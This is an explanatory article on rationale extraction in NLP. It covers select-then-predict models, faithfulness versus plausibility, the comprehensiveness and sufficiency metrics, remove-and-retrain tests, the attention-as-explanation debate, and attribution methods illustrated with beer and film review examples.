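# Rationale extraction: selecting the words and spans that drive a language model's output

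## What an extracted rationale is

Rationale extraction methods in natural language processing pick out and highlight the part of an input text that a model relied on, or should have relied on, to produce an output. Researchers call this highlighted part a rationale. It consists of words already in the text, unlike an explanation that the model writes itself.

Beer reviews are a common example. Reviewers on the website BeerAdvocate write a few sentences about a beer and rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, print a review that gives five stars for appearance and four for smell. The reviewer doubts that the beer is true to its style, calls it delicious, describes its colour and carbonation, and likes its caramel aroma. If a model predicts five stars for appearance from this review, the rationale should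 be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The remark about caramel would be the obvious rationale for the smell rating, but it doesn't support the appearance rating. A rationale therefore depends on both the text and the output, and the same review has a different one for each rating.

### Masks, selectors and predictors

Most work on rationales concerns text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability for each. (The beer model outputs a number of stars, but the same idea applies.) The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a tiny classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It computes six quantities from a review, including how many words appear on a list of positive words and how many on a list of negative ones. It then multiplies each quantity by a weight, a number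 learned from labelled examples, and adds the results. The positive count has weight 2.5 and the negative count −5.0, so three positive words add 7.5 to the total and two negative words subtract 10. With the other four weighted quantities and a constant, the total is 0.833, which a standard function converts into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

Anyone who can do the sum can see why this classifier gave its answer. Most language processing today uses neural networks, which stack many layers of such weighted sums and may have billions of weights. Few of those weights correspond to anything as readable as "number of negative words". A highlight is an attempt to show, at least partly, why a network gave its answer.

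A network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, and papers on rationales often use "token" and "word" interchangeably. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it can calculate with.

A text of n words is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xₜ is the word in position t. A mask h is a list of n ones and zeros, with a one for every word in the rationale. For the part of the beer review that reads "delicious. a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the mask is h = (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), not counting the full stop.

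Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use this notation to describe a model with two components. The selector, s, takes the whole text and outputs a mask, so that h = s(x). The predictor, p, takes the masked text and outputs the prediction. The complete model, m, is then

m(x) = p(s(x) ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position: a one leaves a word as it was and a zero blanks it out. In the example p receives the six words about colour and nothing else. A model of this form is a select-then-predict model. Lei and colleagues, who built an early one, call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", and older papers generally vary in their names for the two.

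Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short, preferably made up of connected phrases, and sufficient to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A mask that keeps every word is perfectly sufficient but explains nothing, and a single arbitrary word meets the length requirement.

Many methods first give every word an attribution score, a number that estimates how much the word influenced the output. A separate rule then converts the scores into a mask of ones and zeros. The most common rule, according to *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), keeps the words with the top k per cent of scores. The choice of k therefore fixes the length of the highlight in advance. If k is 20, a fifty-word review gets ten highlighted words whether the model relied on two or thirty.

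### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can be good in two largely unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The beer review shows how a highlight can have one without the other.

Ratings of different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between aspects in their data, and they trained on a less correlated subset because they expected the full set to confuse the model. A model trained on the full set may well learn that people who call a beer delicious also rate its look highly, and it may predict five stars for look because of the word "delicious". If an explanation method then highlights the phrase about colour,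 readers will find the highlight plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model would still predict five stars without that phrase.

Suppose instead that the method highlights "delicious". This is an absurd reason for a rating of appearance, so the highlight is implausible. But it is faithful, and a developer would want to see this highlight rather than the other because it exposes the shortcut the model has learned.

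The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters most where people act on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, since it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. They think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

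Researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those that people have marked. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with human highlights for this purpose, and they point out that agreement with people cannot establish that the model used the highlighted words. To measure faithfulness, they alter the input. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds when only the rationale is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it weakens when the rationale is removed.

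### Three uses of a highlight

Three kinds of setup can produce the same highlighted phrase. They differ mainly in whether the model can still use the words outside it.

Post hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it. The model processes the entire review and outputs its rating, and the method then estimates which words mattered. The highlight is a hypothesis that may be wrong, because the model also had access to the unhighlighted words, and any of them may have influenced the rating. As Chan and colleagues note, a method applied after training cannot affect how well the model performs its task.

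Several of these methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight to reduce the network's errors. An explanation method can instead compute the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to a particular word's vector. If a small change to the vector for "color" would change the probability a lot, "color" gets a high score. Other methods instead remove or alter words and run the model again to see how the prediction changes.

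Attention is another source of scores. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses attention to combine information from different parts of a text. It computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives an attention score, and a normalising step turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The network then updates the first token's vector with information from the others, mixed in proportion to those weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

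DeYoung and colleagues cite several papers which found that attention weights do not, in general, explain predictions faithfully, so reading the weights as a ready-made highlight may mislead. They suggest this is likely because, by the time a weight applies to the position of "color", the vector there already contains information from its neighbours, so a large weight could be passing along the influence of "delicious".

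Select-then-predict models remove this ambiguity for one of their two components, the predictor. A word with a zero in the mask never reaches the predictor, whereas attention usually gives every word some weight. Researchers have therefore accepted such highlights as faithful when the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. But the selector still processes the whole review. It could respond to "delicious", in effect predict five stars, and pass on the colour phrase because that phrase will lead the predictor to the same rating. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* (Jacovi and Goldberg) describes this possibility, which means that the usual guarantee covers the predictor and not the model as a whole. These models are also commonly less accurate, because the predictor receives less text.

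Prompt highlighting is instead meant to improve a language model's answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. It can write text by choosing a likely next token, adding it to what came before, and repeating. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

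In prompt highlighting, someone marks the important part of a prompt and leaves the rest in place. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the bold and italic type writers use to guide readers. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally as adding an amount to the attention scores of the marked tokens so that they count for more. The model can also do the marking. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), it first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes an answer with matching tags around the statements that draw on them.

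If a user pastes the beer review into a prompt, marks the colour phrase and asks for a look rating, the model still has access to "delicious" and may use it. The user's mark is a request for emphasis made before the model responds, so it isn't evidence of what the model did. Whether the model complied has to be tested separately.

### From annotators' reasons to learned selection

The word "rationale" entered this literature through work in which people, rather than the model, highlighted the text. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to train classifiers on fewer labelled examples. A label marks a film review as positive but doesn't show which of its several hundred words made it so, and a learning algorithm needs a lot of data to learn that. The person who assigned the label has just read the review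 and already knows, so they can be asked.

They used 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. One of the three researchers went through 1,800 and marked the phrases that would tell someone to see the film or to avoid it, about eight or nine per review. For every marked phrase they made a contrast example, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which in this case gives each word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words present. If w is the list of weights, x a positive review and v one of its contrast examples, they added the requirement

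w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here w · x is the total score of the review, w · v is the score of the copy, and μ is a margin tuned on held-out data. The classifier has to be more confident about the original than about the copy, which lacks some of the evidence. Since x and v differ only in the deleted words, this requirement makes the classifier give those words more weight. For negative reviews the signs reverse. The algorithm may violate the requirement for a penalty, which allows for careless highlighting.

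With 1,600 training reviews, adding highlights raised accuracy on a held-out set from 88.5% to 92.2%, which eliminated about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people, and three of them took roughly twice as long to mark both the label and the reasons for it as to mark the label alone.

They also trained the classifier on reviews with parts removed. Deleting the highlighted phrases made it clearly worse, so those phrases contained much of the useful evidence. Training on the highlighted phrases alone made it worse still. Some of that loss may come from training on partial reviews but testing on whole ones. Even so, the words a person would cite as reasons are only part of what a classifier can learn from, so classifying from highlights alone may lose useful evidence.

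People also differ in which words they mark. In a comparison of four annotators, the number of phrases marked per review ranged from about five for one annotator to more than eleven for another. Most phrases had some support from a second annotator, but four that one annotator marked as reasons for a positive verdict overlapped with phrases that another had marked in support of a mistaken negative one. One was a sentence that conceded a film's "numerous flaws" before saying that it "all comes together". If plausibility is measured by agreement with human highlights, the result therefore depends on who did the highlighting.

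In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treated highlighting as a partly random process in which an annotator who knows the correct weights picks out phrases accordingly, so the highlights are evidence about the weights. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that machine-made rationales helped a document classifier as much as human ones did, which made the human contribution look less essential. Its abstract describes this result as rather unexpected.

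Lei and colleagues trained their model without human highlights, using reviews and their star ratings. Its selector learned which words to pass to the predictor, and training favoured short selections and accurate predictions. Human judgements were used only for testing, on roughly a thousand reviews in which each sentence was labelled with the aspect it discussed. For appearance, the best version of the model selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance. A comparison model that selected words by attention weight reached 80.6%. These figures measure plausibility, because they compare the selected words with human labels.

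In 2007 a rationale meant a person's reason for a label, but by 2016 it meant whatever text a selector passed to a predictor. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word because it suggests that the model chose the words with a human-like intention, which it may not have. They prefer "highlight", though "rationale" remains common.

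## Testing whether a highlight reflects the model's own reasons

Nobody can tell whether a highlight is faithful by looking at it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge an explanation's faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement. They also rule out tests that depend on the correct label, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The usual alternative is to change the text, run the model again and compare the outputs.

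### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues wrote this comparison down as two formulas, and most later work uses some version of them. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to class j, where j is the class it predicted from the full text x. Let r be the rationale, and x∖r the text without it. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Suppose a classifier gives the beer review a 0.90 probability of praising the beer's appearance. The probability is 0.35 without the colour phrase and 0.80 with the colour phrase alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means that removing the phrase lowers the probability more. Sufficiency should be low, which shows that the phrase alone nearly reproduces the original prediction. Despite the name, a sufficiency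 of 0.60 means that the rationale is far from sufficient.

Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model is more confident when the highlighted words are removed, which suggests that the highlight doesn't reflect the model's reasons. Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full text, for instance because the rest of the review contains complaints.

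Some researchers define the scores differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, records only whether the predicted class changes. It gives a point for comprehensiveness if deleting the rationale changes the class, and a point for sufficiency if the rationale alone preserves it, so higher is better for both. If the beer example had two possible classes and deletion had lowered the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness would be 0.35 by the ERASER formula but zero by this one, because the predicted class would not change.

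A highlight can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a review praises the colour twice, and the model predicts a good appearance whenever it finds either phrase. A highlight of just one phrase has a sufficiency of zero, which is ideal. Its comprehensiveness is also zero, because the other phrase still supports the prediction when the highlighted one is deleted. The highlight is incomplete, but a reader could easily mistake the low comprehensiveness score for proof that the highlighted phrase didn't matter. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of problem to an assumption behind deletion tests that each part of a text contributes independently of the others. They don't endorse the assumption, and even a simple phrase like "not good" violates it.

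### Controlling for length

A longer highlight usually scores better on both measures, because deleting it removes more of the evidence and keeping it preserves more. A highlight that covers the whole review has a sufficiency of zero, and deleting it leaves the model with no text. One method can therefore outscore another just by marking more words.

DeYoung and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They can fix the length at the average length of human highlights in the dataset. Or they take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words by attribution score, compute the measure at each length, and average:

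(1/6) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], for k = 0 to 5

Here rₖ contains the words up to the k-th length, and the term for k = 0 is zero because it deletes nothing. If the probability drops by 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55 at the five lengths, the average over all six terms is 1.25 / 6, or about 0.21. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way. These averages are called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

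An average of 0.21 means little without a baseline, because deleting random words also hurts a model's predictions. DeYoung and colleagues therefore scored random orderings of the words too. On film reviews, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence from many altered copies of the text, scored 0.187 and 0.093, clearly better on both. On e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges how two sentences relate, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, only slightly above the random 0.081, and a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the random 0.487.

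The averages are also a poor basis for comparing models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that a model's highest and lowest possible scores depend on its inner workings. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) describes networks of the same design and similar accuracy whose scores differ dramatically because training started from different random weights. If one model's highlights average 0.4 and another's 0.2, the first model's highlights aren't necessarily more faithful. *Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling each model's scores by the range of scores that model can get, which takes considerable computation.

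### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to both measures is that they run the model on text unlike its training data. A classifier trained on whole reviews is tested on reviews with words missing from the middle, or on reviews reduced to six words about colour. Its confidence may drop because the input is unusual, even if the deleted words carried no evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be with images. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an uninformative value. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original network failed largely because it had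 never seen such images. Removing words probably loses more information than removing pixels, since neighbouring words repeat each other far less, but a drop in confidence can still come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. They say that if the question is about one particular trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because that model's output changed when the words were replaced. A model trained on damaged text would be a different model. Their own objection is about where the output on damaged text comes from.

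In one thought experiment, a classifier judges single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text, so the altered input is the same for every word. The placeholder never appeared when the classifier was trained on the task, so the output for it depends mostly on the classifier's random starting weights and its designers' choices. If that output is 90% positive, hardly any positive word will seem to matter, while if it is 10% positive, every positive word will seem decisive. The resulting highlight would mostly reflect those weights and choices, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

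Hase and colleagues propose including masked text in training. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label in which only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words remained. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When they deleted random words at test time, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The method of removing words also mattered much less for these models, whereas for ordinary models, replacing words with a vector of zeros could lower accuracy by 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask token.

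The new training changed the scores considerably, and sometimes the ranking of methods. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, LIME's highlights had a sufficiency of 20.0 points (hundredths of a probability, where lower is better) in ordinary models. Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, did better with 11.9. In the models trained on masked text, LIME did better, with 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0. Most scores got worse with the new training. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words that moves the model's confidence to zero or one. They warn against preferring an ordinary model because its highlights score better.

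They also tried a deliberately naive method that generates random highlights and keeps whichever scores best. With the same computing budget, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. They accept optimising the scores directly as long as the model has learned from masked text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives more reason for concern, showing how easily and how far one can inflate removal-based scores. When a method optimises a measure, a good result on that measure is no longer independent evidence. This concern also applies to Chan and colleagues, whose framework trains the model and the highlighter on a faithfulness objective.

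Training on masked text is also of limited use for auditing a finished model, because it changes the model.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. For each setting, they then train five networks from scratch on the modified images and measure their accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the attribution method has identified informative pixels.

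They first tried this on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order, with the useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve useless features were gone. On three collections of real images, the basic gradient methods they tested did no better than random rankings.

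A serious weakness of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained networks aren't the network that produced the attribution scores. A sharp fall in accuracy still suggests that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. If accuracy stays high, the explanation may be wrong, or other pixels may contain the same information. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes the same criticism for text, where a retrained model can learn from "gorgeous" what the original learned from "beautiful". It instead builds masking into the training of the model that people will use, much as Hase and colleagues do.

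The positions of the removed words can also reveal the class. Suppose an explanation method marks the closing words of negative reviews and the opening words of positive ones. A new model trained on the reviews without those words could learn the class from the position of the gap, so its accuracy would stay high even though the evidence is gone. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) count this leak among the main problems with ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test also has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

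### Checks against known answers

Measures of faithfulness also need testing, which requires cases where researchers already know which explanation is better. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites a comparison by Chan and colleagues (not the Chan of *UNIREX*). They compared measures by how often each scored a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the alternatives.

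More recent checks are less encouraging. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method's output, then checked how well each measure recovered the known order of the resulting versions, using images, time series and text. The standard removal measure sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth. Their own measure recovered the order better. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then deletes only a random part of each highlight, so that the altered inputs resemble those the copy was trained on. Like ROAR, however, it doesn't test the original model. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also reports that, for images, existing removal tests are often poor at distinguishing valid methods from random maps.

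Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, gave models a task with nothing to learn. In one version, they shuffled punctuation marks into sequences and labelled them at random. They trained two transformer classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on 8,000 such sequences and ran six attribution methods. The models performed at chance. No position in the sequence was informative, so over many examples the top-scoring token should have been spread evenly across positions. For BERT, the plain gradient method's distance from an even spread was 0.44 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the other five methods.

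Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect this. They were 0.00 for the plain gradient method and close to zero for all the others. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measures can't detect such biases when a model has failed to learn its task. Zero is still the right score for how much a token mattered if the output barely responds to any token. But a worthless highlight can then get a perfect sufficiency score, so sufficiency should not be reported without comprehensiveness.

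Kamp and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which the measures gave conflicting results. Heyen and colleagues applied LIME to four sizes of one model, and the explanations for the larger models scored as more faithful on some measures but not on comprehensiveness.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built inputs for which they could tell from the model's answer whether it had used the text supplied with a question. One question is where Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters. Without any supplied text, the model answers "Newport" from memory. They then add a passage that places the club in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it has used the passage, and if it still answers "Newport", it has relied on memory. They built such cases from four datasets and tested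 five language models with 1.5 billion to about 7 billion weights.

A good highlight should help an observer tell these two situations apart. Sun and colleagues took the five highest attribution scores in the passage and measured how much of the uncertainty about the source they removed, with 100% meaning that none remained. Feature ablation, which masks one token at a time, typically removed 19.8%. Their own method, MechLight, removed 16.5%. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over its rival and uses that head's weights as scores. Integrated gradients (a refinement of the gradient method) and ordinary attention weights each removed only about 9%. Sun and colleagues call this surprising because both had done well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

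The evidence is mixed. Elsewhere the paper treats the same faithfulness scores as support for a link between faithfulness and usefulness, because ablation and MechLight did better overall. Integrated gradients was also fairly good at another task, finding the exact word the model had copied. On a measure that equals 1 if the copied word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second, it scored 0.310, close to MechLight's 0.345 and well above ablation's 0.175. So a method can locate "Ankara" in the passage without its scores showing whether the model used the passage. MechLight also had an advantage because it alone works from both candidate answers. These results cover only short answers and passages that contradict the model's memory, the only situation in which the source of the answer is certain.

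### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Because these measures are imperfect, it is easy to find a case where a given method fails, as Jacovi and Goldberg expected. They argue that tests of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions. One, already mentioned, is that parts of a text contribute independently. Another is that models with identical predictions must reason identically, and a third is that a model reasons similarly whenever similar inputs lead to similar decisions. Critics can use each assumption to refute a method with a single counterexample, such as two models that always make the same predictions but get different highlights.

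This is why they prefer a graded standard to a strict one. A method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. They leave the exact criterion to others. A developer looking for shortcuts in a model can presumably tolerate more error than a judge can.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one such criterion, which defines faithfulness relative to a model, a set of permitted changes to the input, and a tolerance. The attribution scores must predict the effect of each change to within the tolerance. If the scores imply that deleting the colour phrase will lower the probability by 0.50, and it falls by 0.55, the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails at 0.01. The definition also requires that the model was trained on inputs changed in this way. This makes the repair by Hase and colleagues a requirement, so an ordinary classifier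 tested with deletions would fail however good its scores were.

### What a select-then-predict model guarantees

Select-then-predict models seem to avoid these difficulties because their predictors see only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues called such models inherently faithful and reported only how well their highlights agreed with human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that claims of inherent interpretability need the same tests as any other claim of interpretability.

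In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg show how training can lead a selector to act on one word but pass another to the predictor, as with "delicious" and the colour phrase. Their example is a film review that calls a documentary about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was only "disappointed" that it was so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and that people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then respond to "Iran" but pass on "disappointed". Because it does this only when it has in effect already classed the review as negative, "disappointed" becomes as reliable a sign for the predictor as "Iran" would have been.

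Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive, even though the predictor received only "disappointed" from the original text. The highlight shows which words reached the predictor, but not why the selector chose them. A selector can even signal the class through the positions of the words it keeps, regardless of what they mean. The usual sufficiency test wouldn't expose this problem, because the model's output is already the predictor's output on the highlighted words. To find it, a tester has to change words outside the highlight and rerun both the selector and the predictor.

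Anyone who wants to dispute a decision needs to know whether the highlight reflects the model's own reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder and an imaginary selector that passes only the word "nice" to the predictor, which answers "positive". If the model's owner then says that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, nobody can check this from the highlight, because the selector read the whole review.

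They propose a different order, in which the predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then picks a highlight, and a final step verifies that the predictor reaches the same class from the highlight alone. Because the predictor has to classify both whole and partial texts, they include randomly highlighted inputs in its training. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and the highlighted words demonstrably support it, though other words may support it too. In the beer review, the colour phrase would pass the check with its probability of 0.80, and "delicious" might also pass.

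## Finding the influential words in a finished model

A finished model has no selector, so anyone who wants a highlight has to infer which words mattered, either from how the output responds to changes in the text or from numbers the network computes while producing its answer.

### Deleting words and following gradients

The most direct method leaves out one word at a time and runs the model again. If x₋ₜ is the text without word t, and j is again the class that the model predicted from the full text, then

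scoreₜ = m(x)ⱼ − m(x₋ₜ)ⱼ

If deleting "amber" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.84, "amber" scores 0.06. That is easy to interpret, but a fifty-word review takes fifty extra runs, and the method breaks down when a text repeats itself. Suppose a review calls a beer both "gorgeous" and "beautiful". To keep the arithmetic small, let a single number represent each word, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is blanked out, and let the model's output be

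min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

so that either word alone is enough for the full output of 1. Deleting "gorgeous" leaves the output at 1, and so does deleting "beautiful". Both words score zero, although the output would drop to zero without the pair.

Gradient times input avoids the extra runs:

scoreₜ = xₜ · ∂m(x)ⱼ/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the word's vector, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The gradient is the slope of the output at the actual text. Multiplying it by the word's vector estimates how far the output would fall if the vector shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same, but in a neural network the slope usually changes along the way. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is past the point where the output levels off, so the slope is zero and both words score zero again. Some researchers use only the size of the gradient and call it saliency.

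Integrated gradients averages the slope over a path that starts from an uninformative baseline b, usually a list of zero vectors, and ends at the real text:

scoreₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m(b + a(x − b))ⱼ/∂xₜ da

As a goes from 0 to 1, both numbers in the example rise from 0 to 1. The output climbs until each number reaches a half, then stays flat. The slope for each word is therefore 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so each word scores the average, 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Scores add up to this difference in general, so one can read them as shares of a total. The method needs more computation because it evaluates the gradient at many points along the path. Most of those points also correspond to no actual words, so the model is again given unfamiliar inputs.

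LIME works from deletions again, but of many words at once. It draws random masks z, runs the model on each masked text, and fits a simple formula to the outputs:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

The weights are chosen to minimise

Σ π(z) · [m(z ⊙ x)ⱼ − g(z)]²

where the sum runs over the masks and π(z) counts a masked text for more if it is closer to the original. The weight wₜ is then the score of word t. The example has only four possible masks, with outputs of 0 for neither word and 1 for the other three. If all four count equally, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so each word scores 0.5. The fit is poor in places (it predicts 1.25 for the full text), because no formula of this kind can express "either one will do".

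So two methods give "gorgeous" a score of 0 and the other two give it 0.5, for the same model and the same text. Both scores are defensible. The 0 is how much the output changes when only that word is removed, and 0.5 is a reasonable share of the credit. Someone who sees only the highlight can't tell which one it shows.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied them mainly in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, here in both directions, and produce a vector hₜ for each position. The attention layer compares each of these vectors with a query Q and predicts from their weighted sum:

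α = softmax(φ(h, Q))

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

Here φ is the comparison, softmax is the normalising step, θ is a set of learned weights, and σ is the function that produces the final probability. The attribution score of word t is αₜ.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They compared word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On SST, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the average τ was about 0.39 between attention and gradients and 0.34 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

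Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to give different predictions. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found a very different set of weights that favoured words like "was" but still gave a prediction of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either set of weights would mislead.

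Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A trained model must use the same parameters to produce its weights for every text. The existence of other weights that give the same output is therefore weak evidence about the weights the model did compute. The comparison of rankings also has a weakness, since it treats gradients and leave-one-out scores as the standard. Jain and Wallace concede that these measures are insufficient for interpreting a network, and in the "gorgeous" example both give zero to words that matter.

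They also tested a simpler network in which hₜ depends only on word t, and the average τ with gradients on SST rose to 0.69. This points to a likely cause of the disagreement and fits the suggestion by DeYoung and colleagues that attention becomes a poor guide to the influential words once each position's vector contains information from its neighbours, as it does in transformers.

The two sides of the dispute never agreed, but later comparisons give a fairly usable answer. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned BERT on six sets of reviews and scored highlights on versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness where higher is better. On SST, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, plain attention 0.22, and integrated gradients 0.26. Attention multiplied by its own gradient, αₜ · ∂ŷ/∂αₜ, reached 0.39, and it had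 the best score on both measures in every combination of training and test data. Attention weights evidently contain useful information, but a method also has to account for how much the output depends on each weight.

The same experiments show that some of the other scores can mean little. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, the same as gradient times input and better than plain attention at 0.22. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were often higher on unfamiliar kinds of review than on the kind the model was trained on, which Chrysostomou and Aletras call misleading. They recommend using an attribution method on new kinds of text only if it beats the random baseline there.

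### Turning scores into a highlight

Suppose a method scores the words in "Pours a lovely amber with a head that is gorgeous". It gives "gorgeous" 0.35, "lovely" 0.30, "amber" 0.15, "head" 0.08, "is" 0.03, "pours" and the first "a" 0.02 each, and the remaining words 0.01 each. If the highlight may contain three words, the top-k rule picks "gorgeous", "lovely" and "amber", regardless of where they appear in the sentence.

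The contiguous rule instead selects the run of three words with the highest total score. Here it selects "a lovely amber", which totals 0.47, over "that is gorgeous", which totals 0.39. This reads better than scattered words, but it leaves out the highest-scoring word and includes "a", which had almost no effect.

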